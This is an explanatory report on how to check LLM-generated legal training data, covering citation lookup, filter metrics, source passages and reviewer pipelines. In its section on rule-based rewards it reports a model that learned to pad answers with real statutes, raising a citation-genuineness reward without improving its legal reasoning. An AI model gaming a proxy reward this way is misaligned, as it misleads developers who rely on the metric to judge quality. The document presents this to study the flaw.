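# Checking LLM-generated training data in law and other fields without a formal verifier

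## What has to be checked, and why no program can settle it

LLM-generated training data is text that a large language model (LLM) writes to train another model or a later version of itself. Developers trained the first LLMs on text written by people, but Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Autodata*, a paper from Meta's AI laboratory, attribute a growing share of the improvement in models to data that models produce. Such data is cheap and can cover situations that are rare in real records. In law, it also replaces very expensive labour. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) points out that the usual way of making legal preference data requires practising lawyers who can tell a correct citation from a false one, and that smaller legal systems have no supply of such lawyers.

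Models make mistakes, and a model trained on a mistake tends to repeat it, so people or programs have to filter out the bad items before training starts. In mathematics and programming, software does much of this filtering. In law, and in much of medicine and policy, no software can decide whether an argument is sound, so developers rely on partial checks by programs, lawyers, and LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade another model's output. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that most research concerns how to generate data, and that most evaluation looks at how the trained model performs instead of at the data.

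### The forms of training data

A training example is one item that a model learns from. The simplest form is a question with an answer, used for supervised fine-tuning. This training makes the written answer more probable, one word fragment (token) at a time. Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, had a model write such pairs from German statutes and an LLM reviewer discard any that were unanswerable, unsupported or redundant, which left 23,905 of 31,777. Fine-tuning on these pairs also trains the model to reproduce any errors in the answers.

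A second form adds a reasoning trace, the written steps that lead from facts and rules to a conclusion. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, assembled 2.73 million such examples for statutory law. They took the questions and answers from judicial documents and had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, write the traces. To filter the examples, they gave each question and trace to the model they meant to train, and kept the example if that model reached the recorded answer within a fixed number of attempts. This filter checks whether a trace leads to the recorded answer, but not whether its steps are correct. The gap matters because traces are often several times longer than the answers and ordinary fine-tuning counts every token equally, so most of what the model imitates is the trace. *LegalOne* (2026) warns that copying a stronger model's legal reasoning this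 way can spread and amplify its errors.

The third form is the preference pair, which consists of one question, two answers, and a label for the better answer. Training raises the probability of the answer labeled better relative to the other. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Query to Counsel*, started with some 43,000 questions from Chinese legal advice sites. They had a language model write the worse answers, with deliberate, subtle flaws, and had legal professionals review the responses. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* uses no reviewers. It takes a real court decision, corrupts the citations with a program, and treats the original as the better text. A pair is faulty when its label is wrong, for instance when the answer labeled worse is legally sound.

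The last form is a question with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, for reinforcement learning. Here the model writes its own answers, an LLM judge scores them against the rubric, and training favours whatever scores well. Kulikov and colleagues generated 2,800 legal questions from court opinions and other public legal documents, with about 17 criteria each. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, who worked on medicine and science, give the usual formula for the score:

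$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues give essential points a weight of 1.0, important points 0.7 and optional points 0.3. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that meets the essential and optional criteria scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. A wrong criterion does more damage than a wrong answer in a pair, because it distorts the score of every answer the model tries.

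### What a formal checker settles

Gunjal and colleagues observe that their formula has a special case in which there is only one criterion, and a program evaluates it by matching a known answer or running a test. Such a program is a formal checker, which applies fixed rules to determine correctness and gives the same verdict to anyone who runs it.

Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, shows how far automated checking can go. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had made with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean with no human-readable paper, and the Lean community certified it the next day. The checks covered whether the theorem as written in Lean means what mathematicians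 mean by the Riemann hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that theorem, and whether the proof works only because of a bug in Lean's core. Only the first check calls for mathematical judgment, and it concerns the theorem's statement, which people can read, so nobody had to follow the argument.

A unit test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected one, so faulty code can pass if those inputs don't trigger the fault. Still, the test takes little compute, and nobody disputes the result. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) states that all such methods depend on a ground truth that a program can verify.

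Law mostly fails that condition, partly because statutes use terms such as "reasonable" and "bad faith", which have clear cases but no fixed boundary. Legal theorists call these terms open-textured. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example was a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers a car but leaves a bicycle open to argument. A program could apply the rule once somebody had decided whether it covers bicycles, but that decision is the legal question. Legal inferences also depend on unstated assumptions. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) relabelled inferences from real confidentiality agreements by the standard of strict logic and moved 89 from settled to undetermined, a change it attributes to missing assumptions.

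Authorities conflict as well. Two US federal courts of appeals can read the same statute in opposite ways, and each reading binds the lower federal courts in its own region until the Supreme Court decides the question. Rules also change over time. Lu and colleagues discuss a question from a man who had driven drunk in early 2011 and wanted to know whether this would hurt his child's application to an aviation school. China made drunk driving a crime from 1 May 2011, without retroactive effect, so the sentence "drunk driving is a crime" is wrong for his case, though it would have been right if he had driven drunk a few months later.

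Competent lawyers also disagree, even on questions narrower than who should win a case. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, asked three legal analysts with litigation experience whether citations supported the sentences they were attached to. All three agreed on nine of ten citations from court opinions and eight of ten from briefs. The samples are small, so these agreement rates are rough.

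A stored answer key is a poor substitute for a formal checker because the key may be wrong. Lu and colleagues reviewed 500 test questions from LawBench, a widely used Chinese legal benchmark with answers from real consultation sites, and found legal or factual errors in 340 of them. The reviewers belonged to the research team, and a language model had first flagged suspect answers for them, so another group might find a different number, but even half as many errors would make the key unreliable.

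### How a case citation is built

Much of the checking in law involves citations, which at least have a regular form. Verma gives the example *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.*, 339 U.S. 306, 314 (1950). The case name comes first and usually consists of the names of the two opposing parties. The next part shows where to find the opinion. "U.S." stands for *United States Reports*, the series of books (the "reporter") that prints the Supreme Court's opinions; 339 is the volume, and 306 is the page on which the case begins. The second page number, 314, is the pincite, the exact page that supports the writer's point. The citation ends with the year of the decision, preceded by the name of the court if the reporter doesn't already make it clear.

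A citation can look right in every part and still be false. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, quote one that a model wrote: *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993). There is a case at page 348 of volume 995 of that reporter. It is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

Lawyers normally look to a case for its holding, the legal rule the court decided. In *Mullane* the court held that a notice in a newspaper was not enough for trust beneficiaries whose addresses the trustee knew. Opinions also contain background, the losing side's argument, and remarks about situations that were not before the court. These remarks are not binding, though later courts may find them persuasive. No heading marks off the holding, and lawyers regularly argue over how broadly to read it.

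### Three errors in one answer

The example that follows is invented: the state, the statute, the case and the facts. Suppose that section 12-40 of the Westmark Code gives a landlord 30 days after a tenancy ends to return the deposit or send an itemised list of damage. A landlord who does neither in time may keep no part of the deposit, and one who fails in bad faith owes the tenant twice the deposit. The section contains nothing else. A tenant who had paid $1,500 moved out on 1 March, and the landlord sent a list on 10 April. A model answers the question of what the landlord owes:

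1. Section 12-40 of the Westmark Code governs this deposit.
2. The landlord had 30 days to return it or send an itemised list of damage.
3. A landlord who misses that deadline may keep no part of the deposit.
4. A landlord who misses it in bad faith owes twice the deposit.
5. The tenancy ended on 1 March and the list went out on 10 April.
6. That is 40 days, so the list came too late.
7. A landlord who sends the list late has acted in bad faith.
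8. *Harlan v. Dace Properties*, 212 Westm. 2d 418, 423 (2009), so holds.
9. The landlord therefore owes the tenant $3,000.
10. The landlord must also pay the tenant's attorney's fees.

Lines 1 to 6 are correct. Line 8 is a **hallucinated citation** because no court ever decided *Harlan*. The term also covers a citation whose name and address belong to different cases, as in the *Grand Jury Subpoenas* example.

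Line 7 makes this a **wrong reasoning path**, meaning that at least one step does not follow from the rules and the facts. The statute treats lateness and bad faith as separate conditions, but the answer treats them as one. Deleting the false citation would not fix this error, and comparing the final figure with an answer key might not reveal it. If other evidence showed that the landlord had acted in bad faith, $3,000 would be the correct sum even though the reasoning was still wrong.

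Line 10 is an **unsupported conclusion**, a statement of law or an outcome that the authorities cited for it do not support. In this case, no authority is cited. More often, the cited case is real but decides something else, which Verma calls misrepresentation, as opposed to fabrication. Lu and colleagues divided errors in nearly the same way when they told their model to spoil an answer with incorrect statutory references, flawed legal reasoning, or conclusions without legal support.

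### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter can go wrong by keeping a bad example or discarding a good one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a filter checks 1,000 training examples, of which 100 are bad.

| | Discarded | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad examples | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good examples | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of bad examples that the filter catches, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad examples that get through, 20%. The false rejection rate is the share of good examples that the filter discards, 45 of 900, or 5%; many papers, including Verma's, call it the false positive rate. Precision is the share of discarded examples that were bad, 80 of 125, or 64%. The residual error rate, the share of bad examples among those kept, matters most to whoever trains on the result. It is 20 of 875, about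 2.3%, down from 10% before filtering.

Recall alone proves little, since a filter that discards everything has perfect recall. Precision depends on how many bad examples there were to begin with. If the same filter is run on a batch with only 20 bad examples in 1,000, it catches 16 of them and throws out 49 good ones, and its precision falls to about 25% although the filter has not changed. Many studies measure filters on seeded errors, which researchers put into good data on purpose, and precision from such a test does not carry over to a real batch. Liu and colleagues, for example, seeded errors into half of their 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs, and state that this is not the rate in real generated documents.

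### What a program can check, and what needs judgment

Some parts of a legal example have a ground truth that a program can check. It can look up whether a case exists and whether its name matches its citation. Given the text of the opinion, it can compare a quotation word for word. It can also check a date against the day a statute came into force, provided that its database keeps old versions. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) sorts lawyers' problems with AI similarly. A free lookup tool can catch a fake case, and a citator, a service that tracks what later courts did to a decision, can catch one that is no longer good law. But finding a real case cited for the wrong point requires careful reading, and spotting a weak argument requires a lawyer who knows the client.

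Hu and colleagues met the same limit when they designed rewards for reinforcement learning. They used rules to check whether a cited statute is genuine, matching its name, number and wording against a database. They found rules too unreliable for checking whether the statute supports the conclusion, so they used an LLM judge for that.

They also trained one model with the share of genuine citations as a standing extra reward. That share, as the reward measured it, rose from 0.542 to 0.934, but the model's score for applying the right statutes barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669. The model had learned to repeat real statutes, which raised the number of citations per answer from about 3 to more than 12 and diluted the false ones. This was a single small model on a subset of one benchmark, but the flaw in using a mechanical test to stand for overall quality is general, because real citations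 are necessary for a good legal answer but far from sufficient.

The checks can be ordered by how much effort they take and how certain their results are. Each example first needs a source passage from the statute or opinion behind it, so that there is something to compare it with. Looking up the cited authorities comes next, because it is quick and there is no point in checking an example further if it cites an invented case. The harder checks then compare the claim with the passage, each step with the one before it, and the conclusion with the law as a whole. Rubrics also contain legal claims, so they need checking too. Lawyers' time is the scarcest resource, so they review only what the other filters cannot decide, plus a sample of what those filters passed to estimate the remaining errors.

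## Generate each example from a source that can be opened

A developer who wants questions and answers on tenancy law can paste one section of the tenancy code into the prompt and ask only for questions that this section answers. A reviewer can then compare each answer with that section, which makes every later check easier. Without a source in the prompt, the answers come from whatever the model learned in training. Anyone who doubts one has to research the law from scratch, because the answer isn't tied to a particular text.

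Writing from a passage probably also reduces errors. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on 115 questions about German statutory law whose answers depended on amendments later than the models' training data. Working from memory, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached the right outcome on 24% of them. When a program looked up the law in force on the relevant date and put it in the prompt, the figure rose to 87%. ChatGPT-5.1 went from 40% to 83%. Even the low scores from memory overstate the models' ability, because many of the questions have yes-or-no answers. Neither model earned full marks for its legal reasoning on any question from memory, but each did on about half of them with the statute supplied.

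Relying on a model's memory works worst for amendments it could not have seen. But a gap remained on 113 questions about older versions of the law, where ChatGPT-5.2 rose from 50% to 73% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 35% to about 80%. An LLM judge scored the answers, and its scores on 192 answers correlated at 0.85 with a legal expert's.

There is less evidence on training data itself. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) used an LLM judge to look for factual errors in 10,000 documents sampled from each of two synthetic collections. It reports errors in 15.1% of one sample and 8.7% of the other. The judge classified the factuality of about a third of the documents as undefined. Among the rest, about 23% and 13% had errors.

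*It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a corpus that takes its factual questions from Wikipedia passages to keep a model's inventions out of the training data. When a 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH described the subjects of those articles, 79% of its checkable statements were correct. The figure was 66% for Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size trained on over 200 times as much text. The test favours SYNTH because the subjects came from its own articles. On subjects outside those articles, a larger SYNTH model declined to answer 67% of the time, and its accuracy when it did answer fell from 82% to 62%. Neither study compared the same examples generated with and without a passage, so the size of the benefit is still unknown.

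If every training question has an answer in its passage, the model learns to treat every question as answerable. A fifth of SYNTH's factual questions therefore call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge.

### What to record with each example

A source passage is useful only if someone can find it again. Bashir and colleagues store the name of the law, the section number and the text. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 6,149 legal questions, also records the jurisdiction, a standardised form of each citation, and an identifier for the set of facts behind each question. It needs the jurisdiction because it tests the same facts under three legal systems. When a 16-year-old buys an online membership, the contract may need a guardian's ratification in China and a legal representative's consent in Germany, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it.

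One of the questions that Prior and colleagues generated was about a tenant who objected by email to a notice of termination. A fuller record for that question might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Use in checking |
|---|---|---|
| Source identifier | German Civil Code, section 574b(1), sentence 1 | Leads to the official text |
| Passage text | The wording that the model received | Shows what the answer had to rest on |
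| Jurisdiction | Germany | Exposes rules from another legal system |
| Date | Version in force from 1 January 2025; facts from February 2025 | Shows whether this version governs these facts |
| Generating model | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Finds other items from the same model |
| Prompt | Full wording | Finds other items with the same faulty instruction |

The last two fields are useful when an error turns up. If one prompt led the model to confuse two deadlines, the developer can pull every item that came from that prompt instead of searching the whole set.

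If the source passage is saved, a program can run a quick first check against it. In *LegalMidm*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the text of Korean statutes and asked it for a question, an answer and the provision supporting the answer. A program then searched the statute for the quoted provision and discarded the pair if the exact words were not there. This check catches invented provisions but misses wrong answers that quote a real provision.

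Stored sources can also make unchecked answers look reliable. *SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) describes training data for German tax law built from web searches, starting with about 1,800 examination questions. For each question, a program retrieved documents, and a model answered from them and wrote three new questions, which went through the same process. This produced 605,717 question-answer pairs. Fixed rules removed 120,625 of them, including duplicates, answers that the model itself had flagged as lacking context, and pairs with fewer than three retrieved documents. The paper calls the remaining 485,092 "validated" but describes no step that compares an answer with its documents or with the law.

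The choice of source affects what a checker can do later. *ASP2LJ* (2025) picks Chinese statute articles at random and has GPT-4o invent a dispute around them. GPT-4o then screens the disputes, and three law students check them. Random selection covers law that rarely comes to court, but the selected articles may not apply together in any real case. *Multi-Agent Simulator Drives Language Models for Legal Intensive Interaction* (Yue, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from 4,532 real civil judgments and has models act out the conversation between lawyer and client. Kulikov and colleagues also start from court decisions, extracting the issues, facts and holdings of an opinion before a model writes the question. In a judgment the facts and the law already fit together, and a checker can compare the generated answer with what the court did.

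### Keep related examples on one side of the split

Developers hold back some examples to test the trained model. If the training set has one question about a section and the test set has another, a good score may only mean that the model remembers the section. Bashir and colleagues split by section, so that all the pairs from one section are in the same set. An item built from several sections should go into the training set only if all of those sections are assigned to it. Yang and colleagues split by set of facts. Yue and colleagues split by date, using judgments from before 2021 for training and judgments from 2024 for testing.

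Comparing the wording of training and test items is a weaker safeguard. *Legal-R1* (2026), whose 18,940 training items come partly from existing legal benchmarks, removes items that share word sequences with the test sets. But two questions can test the same rule without sharing a sentence. Prior and colleagues counted 39 of their 312 final questions as duplicates because each tested the same amendment as another question, with different people, dates and events. Word matching could easily miss such duplicates, which comparing stored section numbers and dates would reveal.

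### The German statute pipeline, step by step

Bashir and colleagues used a model to generate question-answer pairs from the German Civil Code, Criminal Code, Social Code and constitution. They gave it the text of a section and used a separate prompt for each of four difficulty levels. Every answer had to name the law and the section and use only the supplied text. Their example is section 857 of the Civil Code, under which possession passes to the heir.

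- **Level 1** asks what the section provides. What happens to a person's possession after death?
- **Level 2** puts the matter as a client would, without naming the law. A sole heir asks whether to wait for court proceedings before getting access to a dead brother's belongings.
- **Level 3** tells a short story. An acquaintance takes valuables from a dead tenant's locked flat and argues that the heir, who has not arrived yet, does not possess them.
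- **Level 4** supplies two or more sections and asks for a scenario that needs them together, such as a death in the middle of a divorce. The prompt tells the model to write no pairs if the sections don't allow one.

A reviewer model based on GPT-4 then received only the statute text and the pairs. It could discard pairs but not repair them. It discarded a pair if the question was too vague to answer from the text, any part of the answer went beyond the text, or the pair repeated another from the same passage.

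| Level | Candidates | Kept | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,048 | 9,993 | 17% |
| 2 | 12,194 | 8,986 | 26% |
| 3 | 7,094 | 4,485 | 37% |
| 4 | 441 | 441 | 0% |
| All | 31,777 | 23,905 | 25% |

Bashir and colleagues write that the rejections concentrate in levels 1 and 2, where redundant paraphrases are most common. Those levels do have the most rejections, but the rejection rate rises with difficulty through level 3, then drops to zero at level 4. At the level 3 rate, the reviewer would have discarded about 160 of the 441 level 4 items. Even if each item had only a 1% chance of rejection, independently of the others, the chance of no rejections would be $0.99^{441}$, or about 1.2%.

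The level 4 items may have been good. The generator was allowed to give up and produced only 441 of them, so it may have kept to clear cases. But faults are also hardest to spot in these items, and a reviewer model that cannot work out how three sections interact will find few of them. The reviewer prompt in the appendix has room for only one clause of the Civil Code, and an answer that relies on three sections should fail when checked against just one. Either level 4 went through a different prompt or the reviewer did not apply its criteria strictly, and the paper does not explain which.

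A human audit could settle this, but Bashir and colleagues report none at any level, so the reviewer's recall and false rejection rate are unknown. In their level 2 example, the answer tells the heir not to wait for court proceedings, which section 857 does not mention. A lawyer might accept that as a fair inference, but a reviewer instructed to be literal should reject it.

Another reviewer model might well have kept a different set. *IndicIPR-QA* (2026) had three small models score 4,462 question-answer pairs on Indian intellectual property law from 1 to 3 on four criteria. All three agreed on all four scores for only 8.0% of the pairs. This figure overstates their disagreement about what to discard, since a 2 and a 3 both count as a pass, but agreement this low gives little reason to trust any one of the models.

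Prior and colleagues come closest to a human audit of such data. Two senior law students and a fully qualified lawyer examined 697 pairs that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had written from German statutes, and accepted 312, or 45%. Some reasons for rejection were specific to the purpose of the set, such as the old and new versions of a statute leading to the same result. Others would apply to any dataset, such as combining several questions in one or making legal errors in the answer. Prior and colleagues don't report how many pairs were rejected for each reason, so 55% is not an error rate. But some pairs still contained legal errors that people had to find, even though a far newer model than GPT-4 had written them from the statute itself.

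### What the training results can show

Bashir and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on the 23,905 reviewed pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on 15,734 pairs from a simpler pipeline that used one general prompt and no reviewer. Two tests used sections of the Civil Code held back from training, and two used legal documents from the web. GPT-4.1 judged the open-ended answers. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

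| Model and training data | Web documents, open | Civil Code, open | Web documents, multiple choice | Civil Code, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no fine-tuning | 43.0 | 39.2 | 60.9 | 64.0 |
| Llama, simple data | 35.4 | 37.6 | 59.9 | 64.2 |
| Llama, four-level reviewed data | 55.4 | 59.2 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| Gemma, no fine-tuning | 38.7 | 36.8 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| Gemma, simple data | 41.8 | 46.6 | 66.9 | 67.1 |
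| Gemma, four-level reviewed data | 54.5 | 76.4 | 71.2 | 75.1 |

The reviewed data helped on every test. The gains of 4 to 8 points on multiple choice are smaller than those on open questions, but they don't depend on an LLM judge. The simple data lowered Llama's score on open questions about web documents by 7.6 points, which Bashir and colleagues take as a sign that synthetic data can do harm without proper quality control.

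The experiment doesn't fully support that reading, because the simple data differed in its questions as well as in having no reviewer. In the paper's example, the question is which provision governs the inheritability of possession, and the answer is little more than a section number. A model trained on thousands of such pairs may learn to give very short answers, which would hurt it on open questions but hardly matter on multiple choice. That is roughly what happened to Llama, but Gemma improved after training on the same unreviewed pairs. The simple set was also a third smaller, and its printed prompt lists the other three laws but not the Civil Code, even though the paper's example uses a Civil Code section.

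Bashir and colleagues deliberately left the reviewer out of the simple pipeline to keep it a minimal baseline. To isolate the reviewer's effect, they would have had to compare training on the 23,905 four-level candidates that the reviewer kept with training on a random 23,905 of all 31,777, and they report no such comparison. Their results are good evidence for the four-level pipeline as a whole but very little evidence about the reviewer's effect.

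### LegalOne's synthetic data

A statute usually states a rule without the reasoning needed to apply it. The Chinese project *LegalOne* therefore has a large Qwen3 model write out that reasoning in small steps, using academic papers, commentaries and textbooks as sources. The same model also rephrases real legal texts in different styles. The project uses both kinds of generated text, together with the real texts, in an early stage of training.

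The checks at this stage are mostly mechanical. For rephrased text, a program turns the original and the paraphrase into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and removes the paraphrase if the two are too far apart. A paraphrase that changes "within 30 days" to "within 60 days" would probably stay close enough to pass. Another filter uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

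$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. *LegalOne* drops texts with a perplexity above 30, where a perplexity of 30 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among 30 tokens. This removes garbled text but keeps fluent misstatements of the law, because their perplexity is low.

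For the later fine-tuning stage, *LegalOne* uses models to write reasoning traces from recent court documents, with relevant statutes and instructions from legal experts in the prompt. An LLM judge scores each example from 1 to 10 on reasoning quality, consistency, agreement between reasoning and answer, conciseness, language and overall value. *LegalOne* discards any example with a score below 7.

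The order of the steps weakens this check. Before the judge sees a trace, another model call rewrites it to remove direct citations and phrases such as "according to the reference materials". This is sensible because users will not supply those materials, and a model trained to refer to them may invent them. But the judge then has only the question, the trace and the answer, so it has to assess legal soundness from memory, even though a source existed when the trace was written. *LegalOne* also reports no human audit of the synthetic data.

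Jang and colleagues made the opposite choice and kept the statute text in the training examples, as part of the question. They compared this with leaving the text out and with putting it in the answer. On multiple choice, the model scored 65% with the text in the question and 64% without it, a difference of one question on a 100-question test. Making the model write out the statute after its answer lowered the score to 56%. There is therefore only a slight case for keeping the text in the training copy. Either way, a developer can keep the sources in the record, check the version with citations, and remove the citations afterwards.

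### When the passage is out of date or incomplete

An answer can match its passage and still be wrong, because the passage may no longer be the law. The tenant in the table above objected to the termination by email in February 2025. Before 1 January 2025, section 574b required a written objection with a handwritten signature, so an email would have failed. Since then, an email has been enough. A generator with the old text would produce the wrong answer, and a reviewer with the same text would approve it.

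None of the three fields that Bashir and colleagues describe is a date, so their records alone cannot expose this error. *LegalOne* keeps legal documents from the past five years and favours provisions still in force. This helps, but a 2023 commentary that gives the old rule on tenants' objections still falls within those five years. A developer also can't just delete old law, because it still governs old facts, as in Lu and colleagues' question about drunk driving in early 2011.

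The right version of a statute can be hard to find. Germany has no official, machine-readable public archive of its past statutes, so Prior and colleagues relied on a private website. An incomplete record can also make a reviewer less accurate. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) found this with internet standards, which are also replaced over time. They gave LLM judges answers that cited a replaced standard, along with the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such answers from this information alone, but only 1 when the prompt also included an incomplete record that listed the old standard as in force. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9.

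When warned that the record was incomplete, these three models again caught most of the cases they had started to miss, but they also raised some false alarms. Standards are simpler than statutes, and a judge of legal data would seldom have the old and new texts side by side. Still, a provenance record should cite a source for its date field, and it should not show an unknown date as "in force".

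Case law has the same problem, but it is harder to see. The text of an opinion does not show that a later court overruled it, nor does the text of a statute show how courts have narrowed it.

Passages can also be too short. Section 574b requires an objection in "text form", which section 126b defines. The correct answer about the tenant's email uses both sections. A reviewer that sees only section 574b and follows the rule against outside law would have to reject that answer, so the generator and the reviewer both need the definitions and exceptions on which a section depends.

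## Check that every cited authority exists

A model with the right statute in its prompt can still add other authorities, and the source passage can't be used to check whether those are real. According to a public database that Hicks cites, courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI made up. Looking up citations in a case database catches most invented cases. It is harder to decide what to do with a real case that the case database lacks.

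### How often models invent citations

Liu and colleagues collected court filings with invented citations, worked out prompts that could have produced them, and gave 92 such prompts to eight models. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The models wrote more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and in Westlaw, a commercial one. They did not count real cases cited for the wrong point as hallucinations.

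The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. If each example has five citations and the errors are independent, about 6% of examples would contain at least one false citation at GPT-4o's rate, and about 29% would at GPT-5.1's.

The newer models also cited more cases per document. Obscure cases probably don't explain the rise, because the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases. Comparing GPT-5.1 with the best of several earlier releases makes the rise look larger, and the test covers only free default models up to late 2025. But the test still shows that a newer model can be worse at citing real cases, so it is worth measuring the rate again whenever the generating model changes.

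Web search can reduce hallucination. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, asked models questions in several fields, required a citation for each factual claim, and had an LLM judge find and read the sources. On legal questions, search lowered the share of hallucinated claims from 44.8% to 33.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, but the share for GPT-5.2 with reasoning stayed at about a third. The figures include both claims with false references and claims whose real references don't support them.

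Fan and colleagues separate the two only for questions about research papers. On those questions, search cut false references from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Each conversation had three answers, and between 3% and 20% of the false references in the first answer reappeared in later ones. Finding an invented case in a training dialogue is therefore a reason to search the whole dialogue for it.

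Without search, models are very bad at recalling specific citations. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) turned 1,000 recent US opinions into research questions and asked 21 models for the cases the court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. A real and relevant case counts as wrong if the court did not cite it, so the score does not mean that the rest of the model's citations were invented.

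They also told three small models not to guess when unsure of a citation. Llama 3.1 8B then declined to give one 37% of the time, Qwen3-14B 30%, and Mistral 7B less than 2%. The instruction prevented some invented citations, but correct citations stayed close to zero for all three models.

A model's memory can't replace a lookup either. Chen and colleagues gave 21 models paragraphs with one citation each, either intact or with a wrong volume, page or reporter series. They conclude that models check citations better than they recall them, but their scoring is generous. A model that called every citation wrong and never supplied the right one would score 40 out of 100, and 16 of the models scored between 41 and 47. A model that approved every citation would score 60 if half were intact. Only SaulLM-54B, which was trained on legal text, scored higher than that, with 76.

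### Looking up a citation, step by step

Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, offers a free API for looking up citations. Its database held nearly ten million citations at launch, according to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup API* (2024), and now holds 18.1 million, according to the current documentation, *Citation Lookup and Verification API*.

A developer sends the service up to about 50 pages of text. A parser named Eyecite then extracts the citations and rewrites each in its standard form, so "576 US 644" becomes "576 U.S. 644". A parser with fixed rules suits this step better than a language model. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) cites a finding that models reach only 77% accuracy on tasks involving the Bluebook, the standard US citation style, even when the prompt includes its rules.

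The lookup itself has four main outcomes:

| Outcome | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 576 U.S. 644 | Go on to the case name |
| More than one match | 1 H. 150, where "H." fits reporters from Ohio, Hawaii and New York | Use the case name to choose |
| Unknown reporter | 33 Umbrella 422 | Treat as false unless it is a typing error |
| Valid form, no match | 1 U.S. 200 | Look elsewhere before deciding |

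The service accepts 60 valid citations a minute, so 100,000 citations would take about 28 hours. It skips short forms such as "id." and "supra", which refer back to an earlier citation. A developer can use Eyecite directly to match them to the full citations.

Next, the program compares the case name in the example with the name in the database, a step that can easily reject good citations. LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a trial of a commercial checker that uses CourtListener and requires names to be at least 80% similar. The checker flagged every invented case in the brief from *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous. But it also rejected a real case against the "U.S. Dep't of Justice" because the database spells out "United States Department of Justice", which made the names only 71.7% similar. The reviewer, a lawyer, was happy to check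 such false alarms by hand, but an automatic filter would discard the example. The filter should therefore expand standard abbreviations before comparing names.

The same database record gives the court and year. Liu and colleagues quote a filing that cites *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.*, 2019 WL 1396975, as a Pennsylvania state decision of 27 March 2019. That Westlaw number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, which a federal court in New York decided the next day, so the year matches but the name and court do not.

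Checking a quotation requires the text of the opinion. Verma shows a filing that cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but quotes a sentence that appears nowhere in the opinion. A word-for-word search catches this error, but it should allow for changes lawyers legitimately make, such as "[T]he" for "the" or ellipses for omitted words, and for trivial differences such as "fact checking" and "factchecking".

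A program can test whether the pincited page falls within the opinion and whether any quoted words appear on that page. Both tests need a text with page numbers, which free copies often lack. If there is no quotation, someone has to read the page and judge whether it supports the point.

Statutes need their own lookup, since the CourtListener service doesn't cover them. Siddig, Tugeev and Georges (2026) show how this can work for German law in *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph*. They break each reference into code, section, subsection, sentence, number and letter, and organize 58 codes from the government's free website into the same hierarchy. The result covers 90.3% of the statutory references in a set of decisions by Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

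Their matching rule compares only the levels that both references specify, because courts often cite a section without the sentence. That is sensible for comparing two references but too lenient for checking whether a cited provision exists, which requires every level in the reference to be present in the code. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, likewise counts an invented source and a wrong paragraph of a real source as separate errors.

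None of these checks shows whether a case is still good law. That requires a citator, and the commercial ones require paid subscriptions. Hicks reports that Free Law Project is building a free citator, which isn't ready yet, and testing it on a benchmark made with more than 80 volunteer legal experts.

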